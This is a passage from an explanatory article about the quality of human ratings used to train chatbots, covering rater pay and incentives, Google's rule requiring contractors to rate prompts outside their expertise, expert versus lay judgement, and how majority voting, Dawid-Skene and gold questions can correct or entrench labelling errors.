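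A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox they chose answers at random without paying attention to them, or deliberately chose the worst one. The motive was sabotage, and the contractor didn't mention quotas or low pay. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, International Business Times' summary of Cox's report, quotes the contractor as doubting that this makes much difference, since hundreds of other people rate the same kind of material.

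Suppose 10% of labels come from such people and the other raters choose the better answer 85% of the time. If the 10% choose at random, overall accuracy falls from 85% to 81.5%. If they judge the answers as well as everyone else and then choose the one they think is worse, it falls to 78%. A few saboteurs among hundreds of raters would have much less effect, as the contractor suspected.

Choosing at random is also the quickest way to meet a quota, so a rater who only wants the money might do the same thing as the saboteur. Deliberately choosing the worse answer takes more work because the rater has to read both first. Pay and quotas don't explain why anyone would make that effort, and higher wages might not stop it. Some ChatGPT rating assignments have paid more than $50 an hour, according to International Business Times, but neither article gives the pay of the contractors who broke the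 rules.

### When more money buys better work

Experiments on Mechanical Turk have had mixed results on whether higher pay improves quality. In a 2009 experiment, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts asked people to put shuffled pictures from traffic cameras back in order. According to Mao and colleagues, people completed more tasks when each one paid more, but the quality didn't improve. The Pennsylvania Gazette, reporting on a talk by Watts, describes the extra money as a bonus for accuracy, while Mao and colleagues describe a fixed payment for each completed task. A fixed payment gives people a reason to do more tasks but no direct reason to do them better.

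Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that pay could improve quality in some cases. They inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article of 500 to 700 words and asked 1,000 people to find them. Everyone earned at least 50 cents. Some people received an extra dollar however well they did, and others received it only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found.

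Both groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than people who got only the 50 cents. The quality bonus cost less, though, because many people didn't earn it. The average payment was 97 cents with the quality bonus and $1.50 when everyone got the dollar. The improvement was modest, since people found an extra 6.5% of the mistakes when everyone's pay was tripled.

The size of the bonus and the target for earning it both mattered. In a follow-up, a five-cent bonus did almost nothing, and a bonus that required people to find 100% of the mistakes others found gave no significant improvement. Ho and colleagues suggest that some people may have given up because the target seemed out of reach.

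They then tried the $1 quality bonus on other tasks:

| Task | Effect of the bonus | Did people who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 1.3 more found, out of 20 | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes per extra minute |
| Deciding whether two pictures are identical | More correct answers | Yes, by 0.17 answers per extra minute |
| Copying out handwriting | No significant overall effect | No |
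| Writing down heavily accented speech | No significant effect | No |

People without a bonus already copied 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, so there was little to improve. With the accented speech, they got only 75.4% right, but a bonus didn't help them understand words they couldn't make out. Ho and colleagues conclude that quality bonuses help only when people can do better work by trying harder.

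Checking a date in a chatbot's answer is probably more like finding spelling mistakes, because a rater can often find the date by searching for another minute. Judging a treatment for bladder cancer may be more like the accented speech. Ho and colleagues suggest a cheap test, which is to give the task to a small group at a fixed rate and see whether the people who spend longer do better. The test can mislead, because more capable people may also choose to take longer. But if extra time makes no difference, paying people to take more care is probably a waste of money.

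Fear of rejection can also make people careful, because Mechanical Turk lets buyers refuse to pay for poor work. In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, people told that finding a single mistake would guarantee the 50 cents found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average than people with no guarantee or bonus. This fear may explain why higher pay improved quality here and not for Mason and Watts, since people who are unsure what counts as acceptable work may try harder when they have more to lose. Ho and colleagues think extra instructions in the earlier experiment may have already made the required standard clear.

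The finding probably makes guaranteed pay for AI raters look worse than it is. The guarantee in the experiment required almost no work, and the tasks were short. Mercor's promise to pay for logged hours doesn't guarantee any future work, so its contractors still have a reason to do well.

Changes in pay may also affect how well raters work. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) reports that the size of a quality bonus did not by itself affect people's effort or the quality of their work. But when people did two similar tasks in a row, both rose if the second bonus was higher than the first and fell if it was lower. If people judge pay by what they earned before, cutting it partway through a project could do more harm than offering the lower rate from the start. Mercor's cut from $21 to $16 an hour on its work for Meta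 would be a natural case to study, although an hourly wage is not a quality bonus.

Mason and Watts also tested what they called a quota, which paid people only after they finished a whole bundle of tasks. People put in more effort under this scheme than when they were paid for each task. But it gave them a reason to finish the bundle, whereas a rater's quota requires a certain number of tasks in a fixed time, so the result is not evidence that daily quotas make raters more careful.

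Another option is to pay raters for matching their colleagues' answers, which requires no expert checking. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 social, financial and mixed incentive schemes on Mechanical Turk. People were most accurate when their pay depended on how well they predicted other workers' answers. This works if the correct answer is also the one others are most likely to give.

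A bonus for matching a colleague could backfire with hurried raters. In the earlier example, raters check only 20% of pairs and otherwise choose the more polished answer. Someone who always chose the correct answer would match a given colleague 75% of the time, while someone who checked nothing and always chose the more polished answer would match 94% of the time and earn more. On pairs where the more polished answer is wrong, the accurate rater would get the bonus 19% of the time and the other rater 81%.

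## How well can raters judge subjects they do not know?

More time and better pay help only if a rater can work out the right answer. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, a bonus didn't help people transcribe speech they couldn't make out. A rater who knows nothing about oncology may likewise be unable to judge an answer about chemotherapy, however long the time limit.

### Which subjects have raters had to judge?

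In February 2023, as it prepared to launch Bard, Google asked its own employees to rewrite the chatbot's wrong answers on topics they "understand well", 9to5Google reported, citing CNBC. Contract raters had less choice of topic, and Alba reported that summer that they assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise. One Appen worker, for example, had to compare two answers about the latest news on Florida's ban on gender-affirming care.

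One example in Google's guidelines for Bard concerned the evidence a rater could use to find the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A rater can find a typical dose with one web search. But the right dose for a particular patient depends on factors such as kidney function and other medicines, which a layperson may not know. A rater who finds the typical dose on a reliable website could then approve an answer that is dangerous for the person who asked.

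Raters at GlobalLogic gave similar accounts two years later. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarises the Guardian's report that raters with no special expertise had to check answers on architecture, astrophysics and medicine. The rater who worked on chemotherapy for bladder cancer said she was under pressure to go faster. She imagined someone who had just learned they had the disease sitting in a car and googling the text she was editing. If Google used that text for training, the chatbot could also learn from any mistake she introduced.

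The Guardian later interviewed AI workers who now warn their families against using chatbots. Their complaints included having to assess medical answers they weren't qualified to judge, according to SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, whose author had also done rating work.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Alba that companies create this problem by encouraging people to ask one chatbot about everything. She asked why a machine that gives the weather forecast for Florida should also give advice about medication doses. If users can ask about any subject, every rater will sometimes get an out-of-expertise task, one that needs knowledge they lack, as a cardiologist would if asked to rate an answer about Florida law.

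Some vendors employ people with specialised knowledge but don't give them tasks that suit it. A worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but that the PhDs did the same work as everyone else, apart from one task that drew in many of them.

These accounts show that raters at more than one vendor were given tasks outside their expertise, but not how common this was. The evidence that Google knew about such tasks is stronger, because Google had written a rule for them.

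### The rule against skipping

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip prompts on subjects they didn't know. TechCrunch, a technology news site, saw internal guidance that limited skipping to certain exceptions. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the old and new rules, and Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* describes the exceptions in more detail.

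- **Old rule:** Raters who did not have "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math) to rate this prompt" should skip the task.
- **New rule:** "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters should "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lack knowledge of the subject.
- **Exceptions:** Raters may still skip a task if it is "completely missing information", such as the full prompt or answer, or if it contains harmful content that requires a special consent form.

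Raters with no scientific background could skip a specialised question about cardiology under the old rule, but the new rule required them to judge whatever they could. A contractor wrote in an internal message that they had thought the point of skipping was "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

It isn't clear whether skipped tasks went to someone who knew the subject better. AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe the old practice as passing the task to a more knowledgeable person, but the rule Engadget quotes mentions only skipping. GlobalLogic may have offered a skipped task to whichever rater was free next.

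Letting raters skip tasks they feel unqualified to judge could still improve accuracy a little. Suppose 5% of raters know the subject and judge it correctly 80% of the time. The rest are right 55% of the time, including another 10% of raters who wrongly believe they know the subject. If everyone who feels unqualified skips, about 63% of the labels are correct, compared with 56% if nobody may skip. The improvement is modest because two-thirds of the raters who don't skip are overconfident. On average, six or seven raters would have to open the task before one of them accepted it.

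In its statements, Google doesn't give a reason for the change, but there are sensible ones. Paying several people to open and reject the same task is wasteful. Raters under a quota may also skip long tasks that they could have judged. If nearly everyone skips the cardiology questions, Google gets few ratings for them, and Gemini's average score mostly reflects easier subjects.

The old rule may also have protected quality less than its wording suggests. If GlobalLogic's raters could be locked out for skipping too often, as Stackhouse said Appen's could, some were probably already guessing.

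### When a layperson is the right judge

Google responded to the criticism by saying that raters judge more than accuracy. Its spokesperson Shira McNamara said that they also provide "valuable feedback on style, format, and other factors", according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). Google also told Engadget that the new rule shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only the parts they understood, such as the formatting.

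The case for using lay raters is strong for some tasks. Most people who ask a chatbot about bladder cancer aren't oncologists, so a layperson may be better than an oncologist at judging whether those users will understand the answer. A layperson can also see whether the answer addresses the question, explains its medical terms, contradicts itself, or advises the patient to speak to a doctor.

Patients and doctors can disagree about what makes a good answer. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts gave physicians' answers to a set of medical questions 5.0 on all three measures, while patients gave them between 2.1 and 2.5. The experts' scores didn't vary at all, which may mean that the physicians' answers were the standard for judging the others, so the perfect scores may not mean much. Still, if a company let only doctors rate medical answers, it might train a chatbot to give answers that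 doctors admire and patients dislike.

A rater can ignore the medical content only if the form allows it. A form like NVIDIA's, with separate scores for clarity and correctness, could let a rater score clarity and leave correctness blank. But the GlobalLogic rater who described her work to the Guardian had to rate whether answers were true and choose the better one.

A rater choosing between two answers can't easily base the choice only on the parts they understand. Suppose answer A is easier to read, but answer B gives a safer dose. Which answer is better depends on how dangerous A's dose is, and a layperson can't judge that. The rater will probably choose A, and the label will look the same as one from a pharmacist who had checked both doses.

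In Google's statement, McNamara said that raters don't "solely" review content, which implies that they do review it. Other raters describe accuracy as their main task. A worker who rated for Google through the staffing firm Digitive and GlobalLogic told AWU-CWA and TechEquity, "I do fact-checking all day". She had five minutes per task. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of AI answers they saw.

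Google also pointed Engadget to FACTS Grounding, a test it had just released that checks whether a chatbot's responses are accurate "with respect to given inputs". If a user pastes in a leaflet about lisinopril and asks for a summary, such a test can show whether the summary matches the leaflet. This is useful, but it doesn't replace someone who knows the right dose, because most patients who ask about a drug won't supply a leaflet, and an outdated summary would look correct if it matched an outdated leaflet.

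### How experts and laypeople rate the same answers

Wu and Aji compared paid crowd workers with experts in *Style Over Substance* (2023). The answers came in several versions, including short correct ones and short ones with several major factual errors. The researchers used the judgements to score the answers with Elo, a rating system from chess. An answer gains points by beating others, and a 400-point lead means it should win ten times for every loss.

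When crowd workers judged accuracy, the short correct answers scored 963 and the short answers with major errors scored 955. An eight-point lead means the correct answer should win about 51% of the time. Wu and Aji gave this part of their paper the heading "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" The experts were good at finding factual errors, though they missed some.

In the same study, experts judging helpfulness preferred longer answers more strongly than crowd workers did. The longer answers may have contained more useful information, or experts, too, may be swayed by length. Both groups had trouble noticing spelling and grammar mistakes. This partly supports Google, since experts had no clear advantage on language, but it also suggests that laypeople aren't always reliable judges of style.

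*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) made a similar comparison in medicine. Five physicians, mostly still in specialist training, and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions a patient might ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots and gave ChatGPT the best scores for accuracy, completeness, urgency and low potential for harm. The laypeople liked all three chatbots about equally.

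A company choosing between the three chatbots on lay ratings alone would have had little reason to prefer any of them. The laypeople's uniformly good scores may have been fairly reasonable, though, because the physicians flagged made-up information in at most 0.7% of cases for any chatbot.

The lay ratings also covered different things, such as trust and ease of understanding. For ChatGPT, laypeople tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Thorough answers may simply be harder to read, but a company that rewarded only ease of understanding could end up with less complete medical answers. For Gemini, laypeople tended to trust the answers that physicians rated as more accurate, so their judgement did contain some information about accuracy. The study had ten laypeople and five physicians, so any of these patterns could change in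 a larger one.

Laypeople don't always share experts' preferences, even when they are readers rather than raters. Consumer Reports describes a 2025 study in which people often couldn't tell a chatbot's answer from a doctor's, and often rated the chatbot's higher even when it was less accurate.

Experts also disagree with each other. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes physician review as expensive and variable, but still recommends treating physicians as the main standard for judging medical answers. It also describes research in which the best of five AI judges matched clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining several AI judges helped only a little. So a company can't assume that replacing a layperson with a chatbot will solve the problem.

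The AI judges did better at the narrower task of assessing summaries of clinical notes. In a study by Croxford and colleagues that *AI Consilium* cites, an AI judge agreed closely with people about such summaries. A judge can check a summary against the original notes but may need knowledge that isn't on the screen to assess a treatment recommendation. This difference probably matters for human raters too. A layperson given the right page of a treatment guideline might judge a chemotherapy answer much better than one who has to find the page first.

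*AI Consilium* recommends testing AI judges separately on each criterion, because a judge that agrees with physicians about factual completeness may not agree with them about safety. A company could test its contract raters the same way. If they matched physicians on clarity but did little better than chance on dosage, the company could keep their clarity scores and have someone else check the dosage.

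### When a web search isn't enough

Rein and colleagues created GPQA, a test that shows how little a web search can help with some questions. Its 448 multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and each has four options. Experts wrote them to be hard to answer with Google.

Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field chose the right answer 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after leaving out questions they later identified as flawed. These figures come from the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

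Thirty minutes is twice GlobalLogic's 15-minute limit, so a longer limit alone might not help much with questions this hard. A general level of education might not help much either, because on most specialised questions even GlobalLogic's super raters would be skilled non-experts, like the people who scored 34%.

Most specialised prompts are probably easier than GPQA. Many people who ask a chatbot about a drug want to know what it does or when to take it, and a layperson can often find that quickly. GPQA therefore shows how badly skilled non-experts can do on questions chosen to be hard for them, not how they do on typical medical prompts. Even the experts got about a third of the questions wrong, so a specialist's label can also be wrong.

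Real patients ask some questions that a web search can't answer. For *Cancer-Myth* (2025), researchers chose 25 questions about cancer treatment and side effects from CancerCare, a support website, and confirmed that a simple Google search couldn't answer any of them. Three blood and cancer specialists then rated four answers to each question, one from each of three chatbots and one from a licensed medical social worker.

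The researchers divided the 100 answers into 648 paragraphs of medical advice, six or seven per answer, and the physicians rated each paragraph separately. A rater comparing two such answers would have about 13 pieces of advice to judge. In a 15-minute task, that leaves little more than a minute for each, including reading time, and a layperson would first have to find out which pieces were controversial.

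Expertise can cover only part of a subject. The social workers who wrote CancerCare's answers are good at compassionate support and general guidance, but the researchers note that they may lack the medical knowledge for complex questions about cancer. A social worker might be an excellent judge of how a chatbot breaks bad news but a poor judge of the treatment it suggests.

### Is comparing easier than answering?

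GPQA measures whether people can find the right answer among four. A rater often only has to choose the better of two answers, so the non-experts' score of 34% doesn't translate directly into an accuracy rate for labels. The conversion depends on what the non-experts knew.

If they either knew an answer or guessed blindly, a score of 34% would mean that they knew 12% of the answers and guessed a quarter of the other 88% correctly. If they instead had to choose between the right answer and one wrong one, they would guess half of that 88% correctly and score 56%.

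| Group | GPQA score | Answers known | Correct when choosing between a right and a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts | 34% | 12% | 56% |
| Experts | 65% | 53% | 77% |
| Experts, without flawed questions | 74% | 65% | 83% |

The last two columns are calculations, not test results. They may understate how well the non-experts would do, since they could have had partial knowledge. A person who can always rule out one of the three wrong options and guesses among the rest scores 33% on GPQA, almost the same as the non-experts. But that person would choose correctly in 67% of pairs, because the wrong answer in the pair is sometimes the one they can rule out.

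Comparing two chatbot answers can also be easier than judging one, because the differences show the rater where to look. If two long answers about lisinopril agree on everything except the dose, the rater needs to check only the dose. A rater judging one answer might check five harmless facts and never get to the dose.

Unlike a multiple-choice option, a chatbot's answer usually comes with an explanation. A good explanation can help a layperson follow the argument, but a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can also persuade them. Raters' accuracy could then fall below 50%.

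Some pairs contain two right answers or two wrong ones. If a chatbot gets 90% of specialised questions right and produces its two answers independently, both will be right in 81% of pairs, both wrong in 1%, and only one right in 18%. When both are right, raters may only need to judge which is clearer or more useful, as Google's defence suggests. This will happen more often as chatbots improve.

However, the 18% of pairs with exactly one right answer are the ones that can teach a chatbot to prefer right answers over wrong ones. If laypeople judge those pairs at close to chance, their labels may improve the chatbot's style but do little for its accuracy. If the chatbot gets only 60% of questions right, the share of such pairs rises to 48%. Specialists who write prompts to make a chatbot fail are looking for questions where its accuracy is low.

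Code and law may differ from medicine in useful ways. A rater who can't read a program can sometimes run it to see whether it works, but choosing good tests takes skill, and some security flaws may not show up when the program runs. A legal answer can quote a real law accurately but get the state wrong, or miss a recent change. A layperson could spot the wrong state if they thought to check, but might not know which of two conflicting laws applies.

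### What forced answers do to a batch of labels

To see what the rule against skipping could do, suppose a company has 1,000 pairs of answers. Raters judge the 900 pairs on general subjects correctly 80% of the time, and the 100 on specialised subjects correctly 55% of the time. The 55% is a fairly pessimistic assumption, because it is close to the 56% calculated above for non-experts with no partial knowledge.

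If raters skip the 100 specialised pairs, 180 of the remaining 900 labels are wrong, or 20%. If they have to answer everything, they add 45 wrong labels, making 225 of 1,000, or 22.5%. This means 45% of the labels on specialised subjects are wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A manager who looks only at the overall error rate might still agree to pay for them, because that rate rises by only 2.5 percentage points.

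The overall error rate also depends on how many prompts are specialised. With 300 specialised prompts instead of 100, 27.5% of all labels would be wrong, and with 500, 32.5% would be. Google hasn't published the share of its rating tasks that need specialised knowledge.

An average can hide a weakness in the chatbot, just as it would hide the poor specialised labels from the manager in the example. HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical chatbots, contains 5,000 health conversations and scoring checklists written by 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they remained unreliable in critical emergencies.

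Google says the ratings, "when taken in aggregate", are a useful measure of how well its systems work. Averaging helps if the mistakes are random, but it needs far more labels when each label is less reliable. Suppose a new version of a chatbot gives the better answer in 70% of specialised pairs. Raters who are right 80% of the time would choose the new version in 62% of pairs, while raters who are right 55% of the time would choose it in only 52%.

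A company would need roughly 70 pairs to tell 62% apart from an even split with reasonable confidence, but about 2,500 for 52%. With the 100 specialised pairs in the example, it could easily conclude that the new version was no better at medicine, or even slightly worse. Even 2,500 pairs wouldn't correct for a mistaken belief that the raters shared.

### Drop the labels, find a specialist or use the note?

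The company in the example could handle its specialised prompts in four ways. The table uses an assumed accuracy of 80% for specialists, which is within the range calculated from GPQA.

| What the company does | Wrong labels overall | Wrong labels on specialised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every label equally | 22.5% | 45% |
| Drops the specialised prompts | 20% | No labels |
| Sends them to specialists | 20% | 20% |
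| Gives labels with a note one-seventh of the normal weight | 20.4%, by weight | 45% |

**Dropping the prompts** is simple and keeps near-random labels out of the data, but the company then learns nothing about how its chatbot handles these subjects. Users will still ask about chemotherapy, and the chatbot will answer based on what it learned from labels on other topics. Dropping the prompts is best if the company gets its medical labels elsewhere, or if laypeople are wrong more often than right.

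**Sending the prompts to specialists** is the only option in the table that greatly improves labels on specialised subjects. Specialists cost more per hour, but a vendor may already employ some. If the vendor had recorded what each rater knew, it could have sent the biology questions to the biologist who did the same work as everyone else.

The vendor also has to check that its specialists are qualified. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by Inc. magazine into "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that trained Google's AI. Clients required certain degrees, but a former manager of the work queue said nobody verified them. Internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 described contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and text from a chatbot.

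Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had clear safeguards to remove spam before it reached customers. That doesn't show whether raters had the degrees they claimed, because a careful layperson with a false degree wouldn't look like a spammer. If half of the specialists in the example were really laypeople, 32.5% of the specialised labels would be wrong instead of 20%.

The people who check the labels also need to know the subject. A vendor could pay for specialists and still lose much of the benefit if a generalist can overrule them, as happened to the business expert at Outlier.

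The new rule requires a note, so the labels can be given less weight. A standard weight is the logarithm of the odds that the label is right. For a general label, the odds are 80 to 20, which gives ln(4) = 1.39. For a specialised label, they are 55 to 45, which gives ln(1.22) = 0.20. The specialised label should therefore count about one-seventh as much.

This protects the rest of the data, but it doesn't make the specialised labels more accurate, so the company would still know very little about which medical answers are right. If polished writing misled raters so much that they were right only 45% of the time, the logarithm would be negative, and even a small positive weight would train the chatbot towards wrong answers.

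The company could make better use of the note by counting a layperson's scores for clarity and format in full and ignoring the score for truthfulness. A specialist could then check the facts without judging the style. This would fit Google's defence well, because each person would be judging only what they understood. It wouldn't work for an overall choice between two answers unless the rater also recorded a separate choice for style.

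This works only if raters add the note when they should. Raters in a hurry may leave it out, and those who wrongly think they know the subject won't see a reason to add it. If raters added it to only 60 of the 100 specialised labels, the other 40 would count in full, and about 18 of them would be wrong. The company could reduce this problem by using software to identify medical or legal prompts before a rater sees them, so that the weight didn't depend only on raters' judgement of their own knowledge.

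Google hasn't said publicly what it does with the note. It might give the truthfulness score less weight, send the task to a specialist, or ignore the note and count the label like any other. The new rule would be fairly sensible in the first two cases and hard to defend in the third.

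## Can repeat ratings and checks repair poor labels?

A company that buys labels from hurried raters can give the same pair of answers to several people and go with the majority. This works well if the raters make different mistakes. In Maddalena's experiment, 25 workers with six seconds each did as well as six workers with 25 seconds each.

### Three quick raters or one slow one?

If three raters each choose the better answer 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The majority is right 83.7% of the time with five raters and 87.4% with seven.

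The company could spend the same paid time on one slower rater. Fifteen minutes is enough for three labels at five minutes each or one label at 15 minutes. If the slower rater is right 85% of the time, that label is more likely to be correct than the vote of three quick raters. For their vote to match the slower rater, each quick rater would have to be about 76% accurate. Otherwise, the company would have to pay seven quick raters for a total of 35 minutes.

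The 85% is an assumption, but there is good reason to expect the slower rater to do better on long answers. Three raters with five minutes each all have to read the same text first. With two 500-word answers, they have a combined 2 minutes and 24 seconds left for checking, while one rater with 15 minutes has 10 minutes and 48 seconds. With short answers, the repeated reading takes little time, and voting looks much better.

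Voting can also be a wasteful way to use quick labels. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot beats the old one, and the new version really gives the better answer in 60% of pairs. The table shows roughly how much rating it would take to tell this apart from an even split.

| Who judges each pair | Accuracy | Pairs needed | Total rating time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quick rater (5 minutes) | 70% | 625 | 52 hours |
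| Three quick raters, by majority | 78.4% | 310 | 78 hours |
| One slow rater (15 minutes) | 85% | 204 | 51 hours |

In this case, quick labels are as good as slow ones if the company spreads them over many pairs. Asking three people about the same pair takes 50% longer. So a company that only wants an average can reasonably defend short time limits if the mistakes are random.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

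Now suppose the raters are right 85% of the time on four-fifths of the tasks and only 10% of the time on the remaining fifth, where a fluent error misleads them. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but voting helps much less.

| Raters | Same 70% accuracy on every task | Fluent error in a fifth of tasks | Only the tasks with a fluent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.7% | 2.8% |
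| 5 | 83.7% | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 80% | Nearly 0% |

The company can't raise label accuracy above 80% by adding more raters. Voting removes careless slips on ordinary tasks, but it makes the wrong answer almost certain on tasks where most raters make the same mistake. Hurried raters are especially likely to share errors because they rely on the same surface cues.

Voting also produces a winner when the labels contain no signal. If three people choose between two answers by tossing coins, there is always a majority, and a quarter of the time they are unanimous. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), one hidden assumption of the usual way of training chatbots is that combining labels recovers the true signal when raters disagree.

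In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured how much voting helps with real fact-checking. They had 475 people from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate, then compared the judgments with labels from a group of high-quality raters. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority of about five or six ratings.

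If each person had independently had a 75.1% chance of being right about every sentence, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Fluent errors may have fooled the raters, but guessing could also explain the shortfall. People who knew the answer for half of the sentences and guessed on the rest would also score 75%, and voting wouldn't improve that. Whether the raters were fooled or guessing, adding more of the same kind is a poor remedy.

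When the same people did a later round, after more practice, their individual accuracy rose to 82.7%. One practised rater therefore did better than a vote of five or six unpractised ones. Each rating took about 2.4 minutes in the first round (about 25 an hour) and 4.6 minutes in the later round (about 13 an hour), though the later figure includes people who had help from an AI system. A vote of five or six took about 13 minutes of paid time per sentence, nearly three times as long as one practised rating.

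Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. The extra time may also have helped, or the better raters may have been more likely to return. Practice and time are both reasons for a vendor not to replace experienced raters with a larger number of rushed new ones.

### Giving reliable raters more weight

A simple majority counts every rater equally, even if one is careful and another clicks at random. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates how reliable each rater is and which label is correct at the same time, without an answer key. It works in four steps:

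1. Start with a provisional answer for every task, such as the majority's choice.
2. Work out how often each rater matches those answers.
3. Recalculate the answers, giving more weight to raters who matched more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the true label is *t* is proportional to

*π*(*t*) × *C*₁(*t*, *k*₁) × *C*₂(*t*, *k*₂) × …

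Here *π*(*t*) is the share of tasks whose true label is *t*, and *C*₁(*t*, *k*₁) is the chance that the first rater records the label *k*₁ when the truth is *t*. Suppose the first rater is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 60% of the time, and answers A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone rates them. If the first rater chooses A and the other two choose B, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), or 4 to 1. The method therefore chooses A with 80% confidence, although a majority vote would choose B.

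Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters could prefer A, prefer B or call a tie. The researchers estimated each rater's habits separately for each case, so they could allow for someone who calls too many ties. They then dropped the pairs that were probably ties.

Huang and colleagues also gave more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. A unanimous vote gets an agreement score of 1, while a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters gets 0.03. Another formula then softens the difference, so even an evenly split pair keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one. The researchers report that models trained this way outperformed models trained with standard methods. But if all the reliable raters are misled by the same fluent error, the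 wrong label gets full weight.

They also claim that a rater who gets many ambiguous pairs won't be penalized unfairly. This seems only partly right, because their model gives each rater one set of error rates for all tasks. A rater who mostly gets close comparisons will look less reliable than an equally good colleague with easy ones. A single set of error rates also can't capture that someone rates well on football but badly on chemotherapy. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) cites later methods that estimate task difficulty as well as rater expertise, which should help with the first problem.

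### Hiding questions with known answers

Companies hide gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, among ordinary tasks. If a rater gets one wrong, the company can withhold a bonus, give the rater's other labels less weight or stop using that rater.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions should have nearly certain answers, because a wrong answer to a disputed question doesn't show carelessness. They also argue that gold questions should look like the others, or raters will be careful only on the gold ones.

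They tested this on Prolific with 90 people, who each chose the safer of two chatbot responses in nine tasks. Two were gold questions, and people earned a bonus worth half their base pay for getting both right. Half of the people saw gold questions that looked ordinary, while the other half saw ones containing an instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other tasks: passed both | Accuracy on other tasks: failed at least one |
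|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary task | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from bad ones better, with a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 7. This is encouraging but not strong evidence. Only 45 people saw each type of question, and each person did only seven other tasks, so a gap of 11 points is less than one extra mistake per person. Those seven tasks also had fairly clear answers, and even the people who failed the gold questions got about four-fifths of the tasks right.

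A real project would need more than two gold questions per rater. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest a few tens to a hundred, partly because raters can learn to recognise a small set. Having an expert inspect ordinary labels takes even more work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues estimate that a company would need to inspect about 100 to 500 labels per rater on three of the four datasets they studied, even with a nearly ideal inspector. They point out that a company with enough experts for this could have them write the labels instead.

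One proposed check is to give a rater some of the same tasks twice and see whether the labels match. This needs no expert or answer key. A careful rater will usually match their earlier label, while someone who flips a coin will match it half the time. Repeating tasks can therefore catch random clicking, but it can't catch a consistent bad habit, because a rater who always chooses the longer answer will match their earlier label every time.

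### How a careful rater can fail the checks

Dawid-Skene and gold questions can both penalize careful raters instead of hurried ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks contain a fluent error. Four hurried raters are right 10% of the time on those 200 and 85% of the time on the rest. A fifth rater checks everything and is right 95% of the time on both kinds. The hurried raters usually outvote the careful one on the tasks with fluent errors, so the consensus is wrong on nearly all of them, though it is right on nearly all the ordinary tasks.

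| Rater | Correct | Matches the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | About 77% |
| Hurried | 70% | About 86% |

Dawid-Skene starts from the consensus, so it would rate the careful rater as the least reliable of the five. Repeating the steps wouldn't help, because each round would give the careful rater less influence than the others. The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently given the true label, and that assumption fails when they share a tendency to miss fluently written errors.

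The same thing happens if the company makes its gold questions from hurried labels. With a pass mark of 80%, the careful rater would usually fail and the hurried raters would usually pass. If the company then dismissed the people who failed, the remaining raters would agree with each other more often but be right less often.

Better reference answers can solve this. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid-Skene to combine labels from two AI classifiers, starting from 400 human reference labels. A company could similarly start from labels made by experts who had plenty of time. But those labels have to include tasks with fluent errors, or they will provide no evidence that the careful rater is better at those tasks.

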